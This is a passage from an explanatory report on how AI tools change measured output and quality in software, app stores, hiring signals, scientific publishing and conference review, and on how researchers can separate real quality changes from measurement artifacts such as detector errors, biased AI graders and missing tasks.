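The totals add effects from different groups of developers, so they don't describe a typical person who went from no AI to all three tools. The cell for releases by agents working alone is empty because those agents could not publish releases. Among the other agents, most of the clear gain in releases came from users of Claude Code, who published 29% more. The estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's tools were close to zero.

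Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by about 23% after developers adopted it. Even if busy periods caused all of that increase, they would explain only a small part of the rise in commits with AI. The check is less reassuring for releases, because the estimated effects of AI on releases are no larger than 23% for either kind of AI tool.

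#### The slowest stage

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of the work combines what the previous stage produced with further human effort. Someone has to decide which code belongs together, review it and judge when the program is ready. If the output of one stage is A times as large as before and people put in the same effort at the next, the next stage produces

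(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much as before. The numbers in the formula come from fitting the model to the results for code completion, which AI users had adopted before agents existed.

Code completion multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. The formula predicts that developers would then change 1.55 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Applying it again at each later stage gives 1.09 times as many releases, against a measured 1.10. This close fit is not strong proof, because the researchers chose two parameters to match only five results. If the formula is right, the next stage is such a bottleneck that even unlimited code would raise its output by only 59%, unless people there also became more productive.

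Agents did better than this formula predicts at several stages, which fits with their ability to prepare commits and pull requests as well as code. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises companies to move time and people to the later stages. As agents take over more of those stages, releases may catch up with code.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output. A developer who used to add two features to each version may now add five, and the release count would not reflect the difference. The 30% is therefore better evidence of how often developers publish than of how much useful software they produce.

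#### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores to see whether more software reached the public. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps on Google Play had long been falling until early 2025, then recovered modestly. Additions to SourceForge, an older site mainly for desktop programs, did not speed up.

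The extra apps did not bring more use. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. This total was about the same in 2025 as in 2024 in the Apple and Google stores, and it continued to fall in the Chrome store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

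Demirer and colleagues give two possible explanations. The additional apps may be weak, perhaps because AI helps people write a program but not test it, polish it or find out what users want. The average app would then be worse. Or the additional apps may be as good as earlier ones, but users discover them slowly because space in search results and recommendations is limited. In that case, the average app may be as good as before but have a smaller audience. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

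People can be finding apps that suit them better even as the share of apps with almost no users rises, although the researchers argue at one point that the rising share rules this out. Suppose a store used to receive 40,000 new apps a month, of which 21% got at least ten ratings, and now receives 80,000, of which 14% do. The number of new apps each month with at least a small audience has risen from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may have switched to an app they prefer without using more apps in total.

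Later data should help to separate the two explanations. If discovery is slow, many of the new apps will gain users after their first three months, and those users will rate them about as highly as earlier apps. If the apps are weak, they will stay unused or lose the few people who try them. Agents that write whole programs became widely available only in February 2025, and the store data end in early 2026, so most of these apps had little time to find users.

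## When polish stops being a sign of substance

Few readers can study hundreds of new books or job applications closely, so they choose by signs they can check quickly, such as careful prose. Careful prose was a useful sign of substance partly because it took effort. Now that AI can produce it in seconds, readers may choose worse work than before, even if the work being produced is no worse.

### What a cover letter tells an employer

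Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and half are well suited to it. A suited applicant can write a letter tailored to the job in an hour, because she knows what the job involves and has relevant experience to describe. An unsuited applicant needs five hours to write one that looks as good. If a tailored letter improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth two hours of work, only the suited applicants write one. The employer can find them by picking out the tailored letters, even if he learns nothing from the contents.

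Economists call such a letter a costly signal, following a 1973 model by Michael Spence. It works because unsuited applicants take longer to write one than suited applicants do. If AI only halved the writing time for both groups, an unsuited applicant would still need two and a half hours, which is more than the letter is worth to her, and the employer could still use letters to screen applicants. But if AI cuts the time to five minutes for both groups, everyone sends a tailored letter.

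Real applicants are less neatly divided, so the table shows how the signal might weaken if a few unsuited applicants had always written good letters.

| | Suited applicants with a tailored letter | Unsuited applicants with a tailored letter | Share of tailored letters from suited applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| Some unsuited applicants use AI | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 57% |
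| Everyone uses AI | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |

If the employer interviews ten people with tailored letters, about eight are suited to the job at first, but only five once everyone uses AI. He would then do as well by picking applicants at random, even though the average letter has improved at every step. A suited applicant who spends an hour on her letter no longer stands out, so she has little reason to keep doing it. The applicants save time, but the employer needs another way to tell them apart, such as a test, which may take him longer than reading letters did.

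### Proposals on a freelance site

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, posted from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site gave paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it, but the researchers could.

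The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and submitting an application. Before ChatGPT's release, that time averaged about a minute and a half. They had usable times for 70% of applications. To measure tailoring, they had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.

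#### What changed in the market

The figures for the later period come mostly from March to July 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that would help as much as a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
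| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point on the proposal | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |
| Change in that chance if the worker spent twice as long on the application, with the same proposal score | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, workers who wrote better-tailored proposals had spent longer on them and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, since they were willing to pay for tailoring. They were not clearly willing to pay for good English, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills, which a worker could write once and paste into every application.

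Afterwards, proposals improved but no longer predicted how well the job would go. The smaller number of later hires probably doesn't explain this, because the margin of error excludes an effect as large as the old one. The time a worker spent still predicted a good result about as well as before, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer scored slightly lower. Perhaps workers who edited the tool's text cut some of the detail that earned points.

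Employers responded by paying less attention to proposals and more to reputation. They still gave proposals some weight, perhaps because some employers hadn't noticed the change or because proposals contained information that ratings don't capture. The researchers could see results only for workers whom employers had chosen, so the data may understate the link between proposals and performance in both periods.

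#### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert estimated how the loss of this signal affects who gets hired by fitting a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market with proposals that gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Employers in the simulation could still see a worker's reputation, country and how early she applied, but these explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Price became more important, and able workers tended to need higher pay. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers were 4% worse off even after counting the writing time they saved. Employers were better off by less than 1%, because lower prices more than made up for weaker hires. The combined loss was only about 1%, so who gets the work can change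 a lot without destroying much value.

These predictions assume that only the signal has changed. In the real market, employers still gave proposals some weight, and AI may also have made weaker programmers better at the job. Workers completed awarded jobs at 99% of the earlier rate, so there is no sign that employers received much less usable work, though they may have accepted code with hidden faults. The model also estimates ability from workers' prices and the time they spent applying. If eager workers spend longer applying whatever their skill, those estimates partly reflect eagerness.

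### Scientific papers in complex prose

Editors and reviewers also use writing as a quick guide to the quality of research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from the repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which cover most of the sciences as well as law and the humanities.

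After authors started using AI, they posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not. Estimates for particular groups range from 23.7% to 89.3%. Output rose most among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and less among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are only a rough guide to someone's first language, but the pattern suggests that AI helped most those who had found writing in English hardest. Fluent prose was never a fair sign of the quality of these authors' research, so some of them may benefit if editors stop relying on it.

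The researchers also compared the complexity of each abstract with whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper. Their measure of complexity rises with longer sentences and words. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published when no AI use was detected, but less likely when it was. The same reversal appeared for promotional language.

#### How the researchers detected AI

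Kusumegi and colleagues looked for AI use by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing its word choices with the originals. They then searched later abstracts for the same differences, and counted an author as an AI user from their first flagged paper onwards. This method cannot distinguish someone who had AI tidy one paragraph from someone who had it write the whole paper. It also cannot identify which co-author used AI, and it misses people who edited the output heavily.

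The method could also exaggerate the growth in output. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of human-written abstracts. An author who doesn't use AI would then have a 5% chance of being labelled an "AI user" after posting one paper and a 46% chance after posting twelve. The researchers compared each author with her own earlier output, but an author is more likely to get her first flag when she happens to be posting more, and AI then appears to have caused the increase. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on how productive an author is. They also found a positive effect with other detection methods and thresholds, though its size varied.

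#### Publication as a measure of merit

The publication results cover preprints posted since the start of 2023, and the researchers checked whether each had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024. Even the oldest preprints had only 18 months to get through review, and many good papers take longer. The researchers adjusted for field and month of posting, but journals in the same field review at different speeds, and some authors never submit their preprints anywhere.

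A second dataset avoids these problems and shows the same reversal. It contains reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, including the rejected ones. However, reviewers who recognise and dislike AI prose may mark a paper down for its style, and then neither publication nor review scores would measure the quality of the research alone.

#### Why the reversal does not show that research got worse

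The link between complex prose and publication can reverse without any change in the research. Suppose journals ignore style and publish 60 of 100 strong papers and 20 of 100 weak ones. Without AI, 70 of the strong papers and 30 of the weak ones have complex prose, so journals publish 48% of the papers with complex prose and 32% of the rest. With AI, researchers with strong papers mostly use it to correct their grammar, while those with weak papers let it write most of the text. Now 40 of the strong papers and 80 of the weak ones have complex prose, so journals publish about 33% of the papers with complex prose and 50% of the rest.

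| | Complex papers published | Plain papers published | All papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 48 of 100 (48%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 80 of 200 |
| With AI | 40 of 120 (33%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 80 of 200 |

Complex prose used to be a good sign and is now a bad one, but this could have happened even if every author did the same research as before. Some authors may also have become careless. To find out, researchers would have to compare the merit of the same authors' papers before and after they started using AI, ideally with graders who could not see the original prose. Kusumegi and colleagues followed authors over time to measure how many papers they posted, but their publication results compare one paper with another rather than each author's earlier and later work.

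The reversal is better evidence that editors can no longer use complex prose as a shortcut. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the author's reputation and institution instead, which could reduce the benefit to researchers outside the best-known universities. Employers on Freelancer.com made a similar switch, and most applicants there had never won a job on the site.

### When cheap polish reduces real work

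Authors may also change how they work once polish is cheap. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model an author who divides her effort between substance, x, and presentation, y. For an author of average ability, the cost of this effort is

½(χx² + 2ρxy + κy²).

Here χ (chi) is the cost of substance, κ (kappa) is the cost of presentation, and ρ (rho) measures how much the two compete for her time. If each unit of substance earns her A and each unit of presentation earns her B, her best choice of substance is

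x = (κA − ρB) / (χκ − ρ²).

The table works this out for A = 2 and B = 1.

| | χ | κ | ρ | Substance | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| Cheaper polish | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.71 | 1.14 |
| Cheaper execution | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| Both cheaper | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| Polish at the push of a button | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

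In the second row, making polishing easier reduces substance because the author does more of it. Polishing still takes time, so less is left for the research, much as a worker neglects the hidden features of her work when her employer rewards the visible ones. Help with execution, such as coding, calculation and data, has the opposite effect because it makes the research itself easier.

Neither result holds in every case. If AI polishes a paper without taking any of the author's time, ρ falls to zero and she does more research than at the start. In intermediate cases, substance falls only if the cost of polish drops a lot relative to the competition for her time. Bichler and Gopal assume that AI cannot reduce the cost of having an idea and interpreting the results, which limits the gain from lower execution costs. If that cost is 0.6 in the example, substance can never rise above about 3.3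 at the original cost of polish. Better AI might lower this cost too, which would encourage more real work but could also bring in more valid papers of little interest.

These results also assume that the rewards stay the same. But reviewers help to set the rewards, so the researchers ask when a journal encourages more substance than a platform that only runs automatic checks. If only substance counts, the journal does better as long as the ratio of its reviewers' reward for a unit of presentation to their reward for a unit of substance stays below κ/ρ. In the example, this limit is 4 at first and falls to 2 once presentation takes half as much effort. A journal whose reviewers reward presentation three times as much as substance would therefore do better than the platform at first and worse later, even though its reviewers had not changed.

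In the model, reviewers can still have reason to reward polish when it takes little effort to produce. More able authors produce more of both substance and polish, so polish still helps predict which papers are good. It stops doing so if enough submissions are polished but have no substance. Suppose genuine papers average 1 unit of polish, empty ones average 2, and the standard deviation of authors' ability is half its mean. Once more than a quarter of submissions are empty, a reviewer should count polish against a paper. The reversal in the preprint data could also have arisen this way, even if genuine authors were working as well as before.

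Bichler and Gopal suggest that journals commit to ignoring presentation, for example by using a form on which reviewers assess the contribution and the evidence before giving their overall opinion. Reviewers would lose some useful information, but authors would have less reason to spend time on polish. A journal can't use the model to decide whether this is worthwhile, because nobody has measured these effects for real authors. Reading for substance alone is also hard. The paper cites a trial in a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected ones.

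### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

In theoretical computer science, substance has also become easier to produce. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons for new rules at the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing, one of the field's leading conferences. The conference's committee writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. A correct and important proof is therefore no longer a sign that its authors could answer questions about it. The conference needs authors who can, because it is also a place for researchers to learn from one another.

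The committee also feared it could not discuss so many papers properly. STOC received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions to ICLR had tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000.

The new rules limit each author to five submissions. Reviewers can now see authors' names, and all submitted papers are public. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and rule out an AI-generated presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video and should ignore its production quality, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors may use AI for the research and the writing if they disclose it.

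#### Whether the video is a costly signal

Like the old cover letter, the video takes some authors much more work than others. Someone who worked out a proof can probably prepare a talk on it in an afternoon, while someone who got it from an AI system has to learn it first. If she learns it, the conference has what it wanted. In this respect the video is better than a cover letter, which may take hours to write and be of no further use to anyone.

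The video is still a weaker test than a conversation, since nobody asks the speaker questions and only one author has to appear. An author could read out an AI-written script, although Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, thinks viewers would easily notice. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), he also worries that reviewers will judge a paper by its video, which would put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage. AI had recently made writing easier for many of these authors.

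Checking this signal takes time too. Watching a 25-minute video for each of 1,665 submissions would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is manageable for a conference of this size, but ICLR's 60,000 submissions would take 25,000 hours at the same rate.

A limit of five papers per author gives someone with eight a reason to choose her best. It doesn't stop a newcomer from submitting a single AI-generated paper, and newcomers who don't know the field's standards were one of the committee's main concerns. Computational Complexity adds that the limit may hurt students whose adviser has many papers. Making submissions public may deter both prolific authors and newcomers from sending in poor papers, because colleagues can see who submitted them.

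STOC's call for papers also promises to give substantial weight to clear exposition. If AI makes clear exposition easy to produce, this policy could reward the kind of effort that Bichler and Gopal want reviewers to ignore. But reviewers can't judge a difficult proof without a clear explanation, so the committee may have good reason to insist on one.

#### The first results

STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers just after the deadline in early November 2026, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. Submissions therefore rose sharply despite the rules, though they might have risen more without them. The list also included papers that still needed a video, which was due two weeks later, and STOC treated any paper without one by then as withdrawn. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027.

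University departments have the same problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated, which makes them harder to interpret. He also expects candidates to word their disclosures of AI use carefully once committees judge them on it. A group of theory faculty has proposed that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands these works, for instance in a blackboard talk. The cut-off date implies that a long list of older papers is a better sign of ability than a long list of new ones. Even the older lists were an imperfect sign, because researchers already split their results into the smallest papers a conference would accept.

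## How to tell a change in quality from a change in measurement

Grades, ratings and merge rates may all mean something different once people use AI, which is a problem for researchers who study quality as well as for hiring committees. An average grade can change because the same people do better or worse work, because different people are doing the work, or because graders now grade the same work differently.

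### Splitting the change into parts

A country's average productivity can rise because its firms improve, or because weak firms close and strong ones open. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, derived a formula that separates these causes. Applied to people's work, and with a term added for the measure itself, it becomes

change in measured average = (S₂ − S₁) + e(E₂ − S₂) + x(S₁ − X₁) + (B₂ − B₁).

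S₁ and S₂ are the average quality, before and after, of work by people who produce in both periods. E₂ is the average quality of newcomers' work, and e is its share of all work in the later period. X₁ is the average quality of earlier work by people who then stop producing, and x is its share of all work in the earlier period. B₁ and B₂ are the average amounts by which the measure overstates quality in each period. So S₂ − S₁ is the change in quality among people who produce in both periods, the two middle terms are the effect of changes in who produces, and B₂ − B₁ is the change in how much the measure overstates quality.

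Suppose 100 people improve their scores from 70 to 72 while AI brings in 100 newcomers whose work scores 50. Nobody leaves, and quality is measured the same way as before. The average falls from 70 to 61. The original workers' improvement adds 2 points, and the newcomers' arrival changes the average by 0.5 × (50 − 72) = −11 points. A manager who sees only the average would conclude that work has got much worse, although all the original workers are doing better.

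An older method compares both groups with the earlier average of 70. It puts the newcomers' contribution at −10 and the continuing producers' at only +1, because the latter now supply half of the work. Melitz and Polanec prefer to compare newcomers with what the others produce now, so the newcomers' contribution is the difference between the current average, 61, and what it would be without them, 72.

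The easiest way to check whether a change comes from who is producing the work is to look only at people who were there throughout. At the company that doubled its pull requests, He et al. found that the 246 developers active both in early 2025 and in April 2026 went from 22.9 to 49.3 pull requests a month, a 2.15-fold rise, compared with 2.09-fold for everyone. Newcomers therefore did not cause the increase. The same check on Amazon's e-books had a different result, with most of the gap in ratings coming from who chose to use AI.

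Continuing producers can also lower the average if their shares of the output change. If one analyst's reports score 80 and another's score 60, and each writes one, the average is 70. If the weaker analyst then writes three, the average falls to 65, though neither analyst has got worse. Melitz and Polanec also separate this effect, by comparing the average per producer with the average per unit of output. Giving each producer equal weight can make the estimate less precise. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) had a margin of error about twice as wide when it weighted developers equally as when it counted up to 50 pull requests from each, because most developers open only a few.

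### When the grade rises and the work gets worse

A grade can also rise while quality falls. Suppose a grade gives equal weight to polish and substance, and AI raises polish from 60 to 90 while substance falls from 70 to 60. The grade rises from 65 to 75. If managers need only the substance, quality has fallen by 10 points. The grade was 5 points below quality and is now 15 points above it, so the change in measurement is +20 points.

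| | Continuing producers | Who produces | The measure | Change in measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers score 50 | +2 | −11 | 0 | −9 |
| Polish rises, substance falls | −10 | 0 | +20 | +10 |

If managers also value polish, the new reports are better on balance when polish makes up more than a quarter of what they want, and worse when it makes up less. Researchers can avoid hiding the choice of how much weight to give polish by reporting it separately from substance. Because the Boston Consulting Group experiment did this, it could show that memos became more persuasive while fewer recommended the right brand.

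Tests with right answers also miss some aspects of quality. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) report in *AI is writing more research code* that AI agents scored 77% to 81% on a test used to hire research assistants. But the agents' code was complex, and the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear. Both problems would matter to an economist who has to defend the results.

Studies also vary widely in what they measure. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different indicators of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. Results based on people's perceptions were positive more often than results based on objective measures. A summary that counts favourable studies will therefore tend to overstate the benefits of AI.

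### Targets that distort the measure

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Targets usually make work look better than it is, because people find ways to raise the number without improving the work.

A measure can stop tracking quality even if nobody games it. Developers at the company with the doubling target merged 91% of their pull requests at first and 85% later. These figures are weak evidence that quality held up fairly well, because human reviewers were by then looking at a much smaller share of the changes, so He and colleagues put little weight on the merge rate.

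Output counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI or better work. *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring developers' productivity, reports that pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation where AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. Someone who worked there could not tell what the extra code was worth. The paper recommends treating code volume as a warning signal instead of a goal.

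A better check on quality is one that nobody's pay depends on. For example, outside experts could grade a random sample of finished reports each month. If the analysts don't know which reports the experts will pick, they can't save their effort for those.

### Mistakes about who used AI

Most studies of everyday work have to guess who used AI, and wrong guesses usually make its effect look smaller. Suppose 100 texts written with AI average 60 points for quality and 100 written without it average 70. A detector flags 80% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The flagged texts then average 61.1 and the rest 68.2, so a true gap of 10 points looks like a gap of about 7.

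If good AI-assisted work is harder to detect, the measured gap in quality between work done with and without AI will be too large rather than too small. Suppose writers who don't use AI score 70. Half of the writers who use AI edit its text carefully and also score 70, while the other half don't edit it and score 50. If the detector flags only the unedited texts, the gap appears to be 20 points instead of 10.

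Asking authors whether they used AI is unreliable because many don't disclose it. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, cite a study of journals in early 2025 in which papers with statistical traces of AI outnumbered papers with a disclosure by roughly 40 to one. Detectors have weaknesses too. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that accuracy drops sharply for short texts and that two detectors may disagree about the same essay. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four detectors on more than 200,000 samples and found that they worked less well on texts from underrepresented groups. However, the essay paper notes that carefully developed detectors need not disadvantage non-native speakers of English.

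Researchers can correct for errors they have measured. The usual formula is

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate).

In the example with 200 texts, the detector flags 45%, and the formula gives the correct 50%: (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measures the error rates of six detectors separately for different text lengths and for English and other languages. It estimates false flags partly from web pages that predate capable language models. The gap in quality also needs correcting. About 89% of the flagged texts involve AI, compared with 18% of the rest, so dividing the apparent gap of 7.1 points by the difference of 0.71 gives the true gap of 10 points. This correction works only if detection does not depend on quality. Records of what people used, or random assignment, avoid the problem.

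### Graders who know or suspect

Graders usually mark work down when they believe AI helped produce it, so a study can exaggerate a loss in quality or miss a gain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that revealing AI assistance lowers the perceived quality of a manuscript by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. If AI improved manuscripts by 0.3 points, graders who knew it had been used would score them about the same as manuscripts written without it.

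The penalty for using AI is not universal. Leysen and colleagues describe an experiment in which machine learning experts rated abstracts written by people, generated by AI or edited by AI. Experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess. Another study they cite found that reviewers marked down weak papers that contained detected AI text, but not strong ones.

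Hiding the AI label from graders may not be enough, because they can guess from the style whether AI was used. Some grading schemes even include this judgement. The rubric in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), an experiment with students, has a row for how human the essay seems. If that row counts towards the total, an excellent essay that sounds like AI will lose marks.

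When graders are judging only substance, researchers could first rewrite every text in the same plain style. They could also label a few randomly chosen texts "written with AI" to measure how much the label lowers grades. Leysen and colleagues ran a similar test on AI reviewers, using 150 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR and changing only the statement of how AI was used. Statements about help with writing, coding or research made no significant difference, but every AI reviewer gave lower ratings on average when the statement attributed all the work to AI. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested such statements on human reviewers.

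### AI models as graders

Many studies use AI models as graders because they are cheap (Leysen and colleagues paid about 5.8 cents per review) and don't tire. These graders tend to favour text written by AI, which can hide a fall in quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share this preference, with no detectable extra preference for their own writing. If so, researchers can't remove the bias by choosing a grader from a different company than the model that helped write the text.

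Individual models may still differ in how they rate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other models' ratings of the same answers. On one dataset, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%. Some of this difference may reflect quality, since a model that rates its own answers highly may have answered well. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each model's ratings with separate "gold" judgements that stand in for actual quality.

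AI graders also disagree about ordinary papers. When the statement in Leysen and colleagues' experiment declared no AI use, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of the papers as at least a weak accept, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rated only 7% that highly. Strictness does no harm if it applies equally to every paper, but the models also ranked the papers differently. The correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the pair.

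In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), an AI grader gave higher marks to work by social scientists who had already adopted coding agents than to work by those who had not. The adopters may have done better research, both before and after adopting, or the way their papers read may have raised their marks.

The remedy is to have experts grade a sample from each group. Suppose an AI grader gives an average score of 80 to reports written with AI and 74 to reports written without it, while experts give samples from the two groups averages of 73 and 72. The AI grader overrates the first group by 7 points and the second by 2, so the real gap is 1 point instead of 6.

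AI may be more useful for finding specific errors than for giving overall marks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI systems find in policy research. The first reasoning models found about 30%, and by July 2026 the best model found 99% of the errors in the main test. Such a grader might notice a late delivery that a busy manager misses. Researchers also have to count false alarms, because a system that flags every sentence would find every error.

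### Standards that move

When good drafts become common, reviewers may expect more and give lower marks to work of the same quality. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23%, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The drafts may have been worse, but reviewers may also have become stricter, perhaps because they distrusted code written by AI. Where reviewers become more lenient, as they may have done at the company that doubled its pull requests, work of the same quality gets higher marks.

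Regrading old work can separate a change in quality from a change in the grading standard. Suppose managers gave reports an average of 7.0 in 2023 and 6.8 in 2026. The company removes the dates from some 2023 reports, mixes them with new ones and asks today's managers to grade them all. If the old reports now average 6.2 and the new ones still average 6.8, quality has risen by 0.6 points and the standard by 0.8. The graders would need to judge the old reports on the information available when the analysts wrote them.

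### Defects that appear after the study ends

A short study tends to miss differences in hidden faults. Suppose changes made with AI eventually cause 15 defects per 100 changes and other changes cause 10, but only a fifth of defects are found within three months. A three-month study would find 3 defects per 100 changes with AI and 2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reversal rates over 90 days have the same limitation.

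Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked code for longer. They examined 302,600 commits whose records named an AI tool and used checking programs to find the problems each commit introduced. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Most problems were patterns that make code harder to maintain, but some were bugs. In one Intel project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The error stayed for more than three weeks, so a study that followed the change for only two weeks would have counted it as sound.

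Without the same figure for people's commits, the 22.7% does not show that AI code holds up worse over time than human code. It may also overstate how long problems last, because developers had had little time to fix the newest ones. A fair comparison would follow work done in the same months, by people with and without AI, for the same length of time.

### METR's missing tasks

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter an experiment. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, had this problem in its second study of software developers, as Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). From August 2025, the study's 57 experienced developers proposed tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed AI on some tasks and banned it on others, then compared how long the tasks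 took.

In METR's first study, with tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, they took 18% less time for developers who had also been in the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers the second study's figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

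Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, an average of 38%. If she submits only the first six, the study finds a saving of 10%. Randomisation makes this estimate right for those six tasks, but not for all ten. METR therefore thinks its results understate how much AI speeds developers up.

METR measured speed, so the study does not show whether the code got better or worse. Missing tasks would distort a study of quality too, but the direction is harder to predict. People may withhold dull tasks that they do carelessly by hand, in which case a quality study would miss an improvement. Or they may withhold large jobs in which AI writes more code than anyone can check, in which case it would miss a decline.

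Unfinished tasks can also distort comparisons of quality. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Suppose a developer has five easy tasks and five hard ones in each condition, and her work scores 80 on easy tasks and 60 on hard ones, whether or not she uses AI. If she finishes everything with AI but gives up on three of the hard tasks without it, her finished work averages 70 with AI and 74 without it. AI appears to lower quality by 4 points, although it only helped her finish more of the hard tasks.

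Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so comparing finishing times mixes speed with quality. The illustrators' experiment avoided this by scoring pictures every 15 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot with a similar approach, in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two AI models chosen at random. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

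Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding back tasks they would rather do with AI. The result is also a comparison at equal quality, at least to the extent that running time measures quality. But the pilot compared two AI models with each other, and running time is easy to see. A study of hidden quality would need a task where people can do well on the obvious measure and still get something important wrong.

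### A study that would answer the question

Suppose a company wants to know whether AI makes its analysts' weekly reports worse. It could give the AI system to a random half of its offices. Choosing whole offices is better than choosing individuals, because analysts who share a manager are held to the same standards, and those standards may change once some of them use AI.

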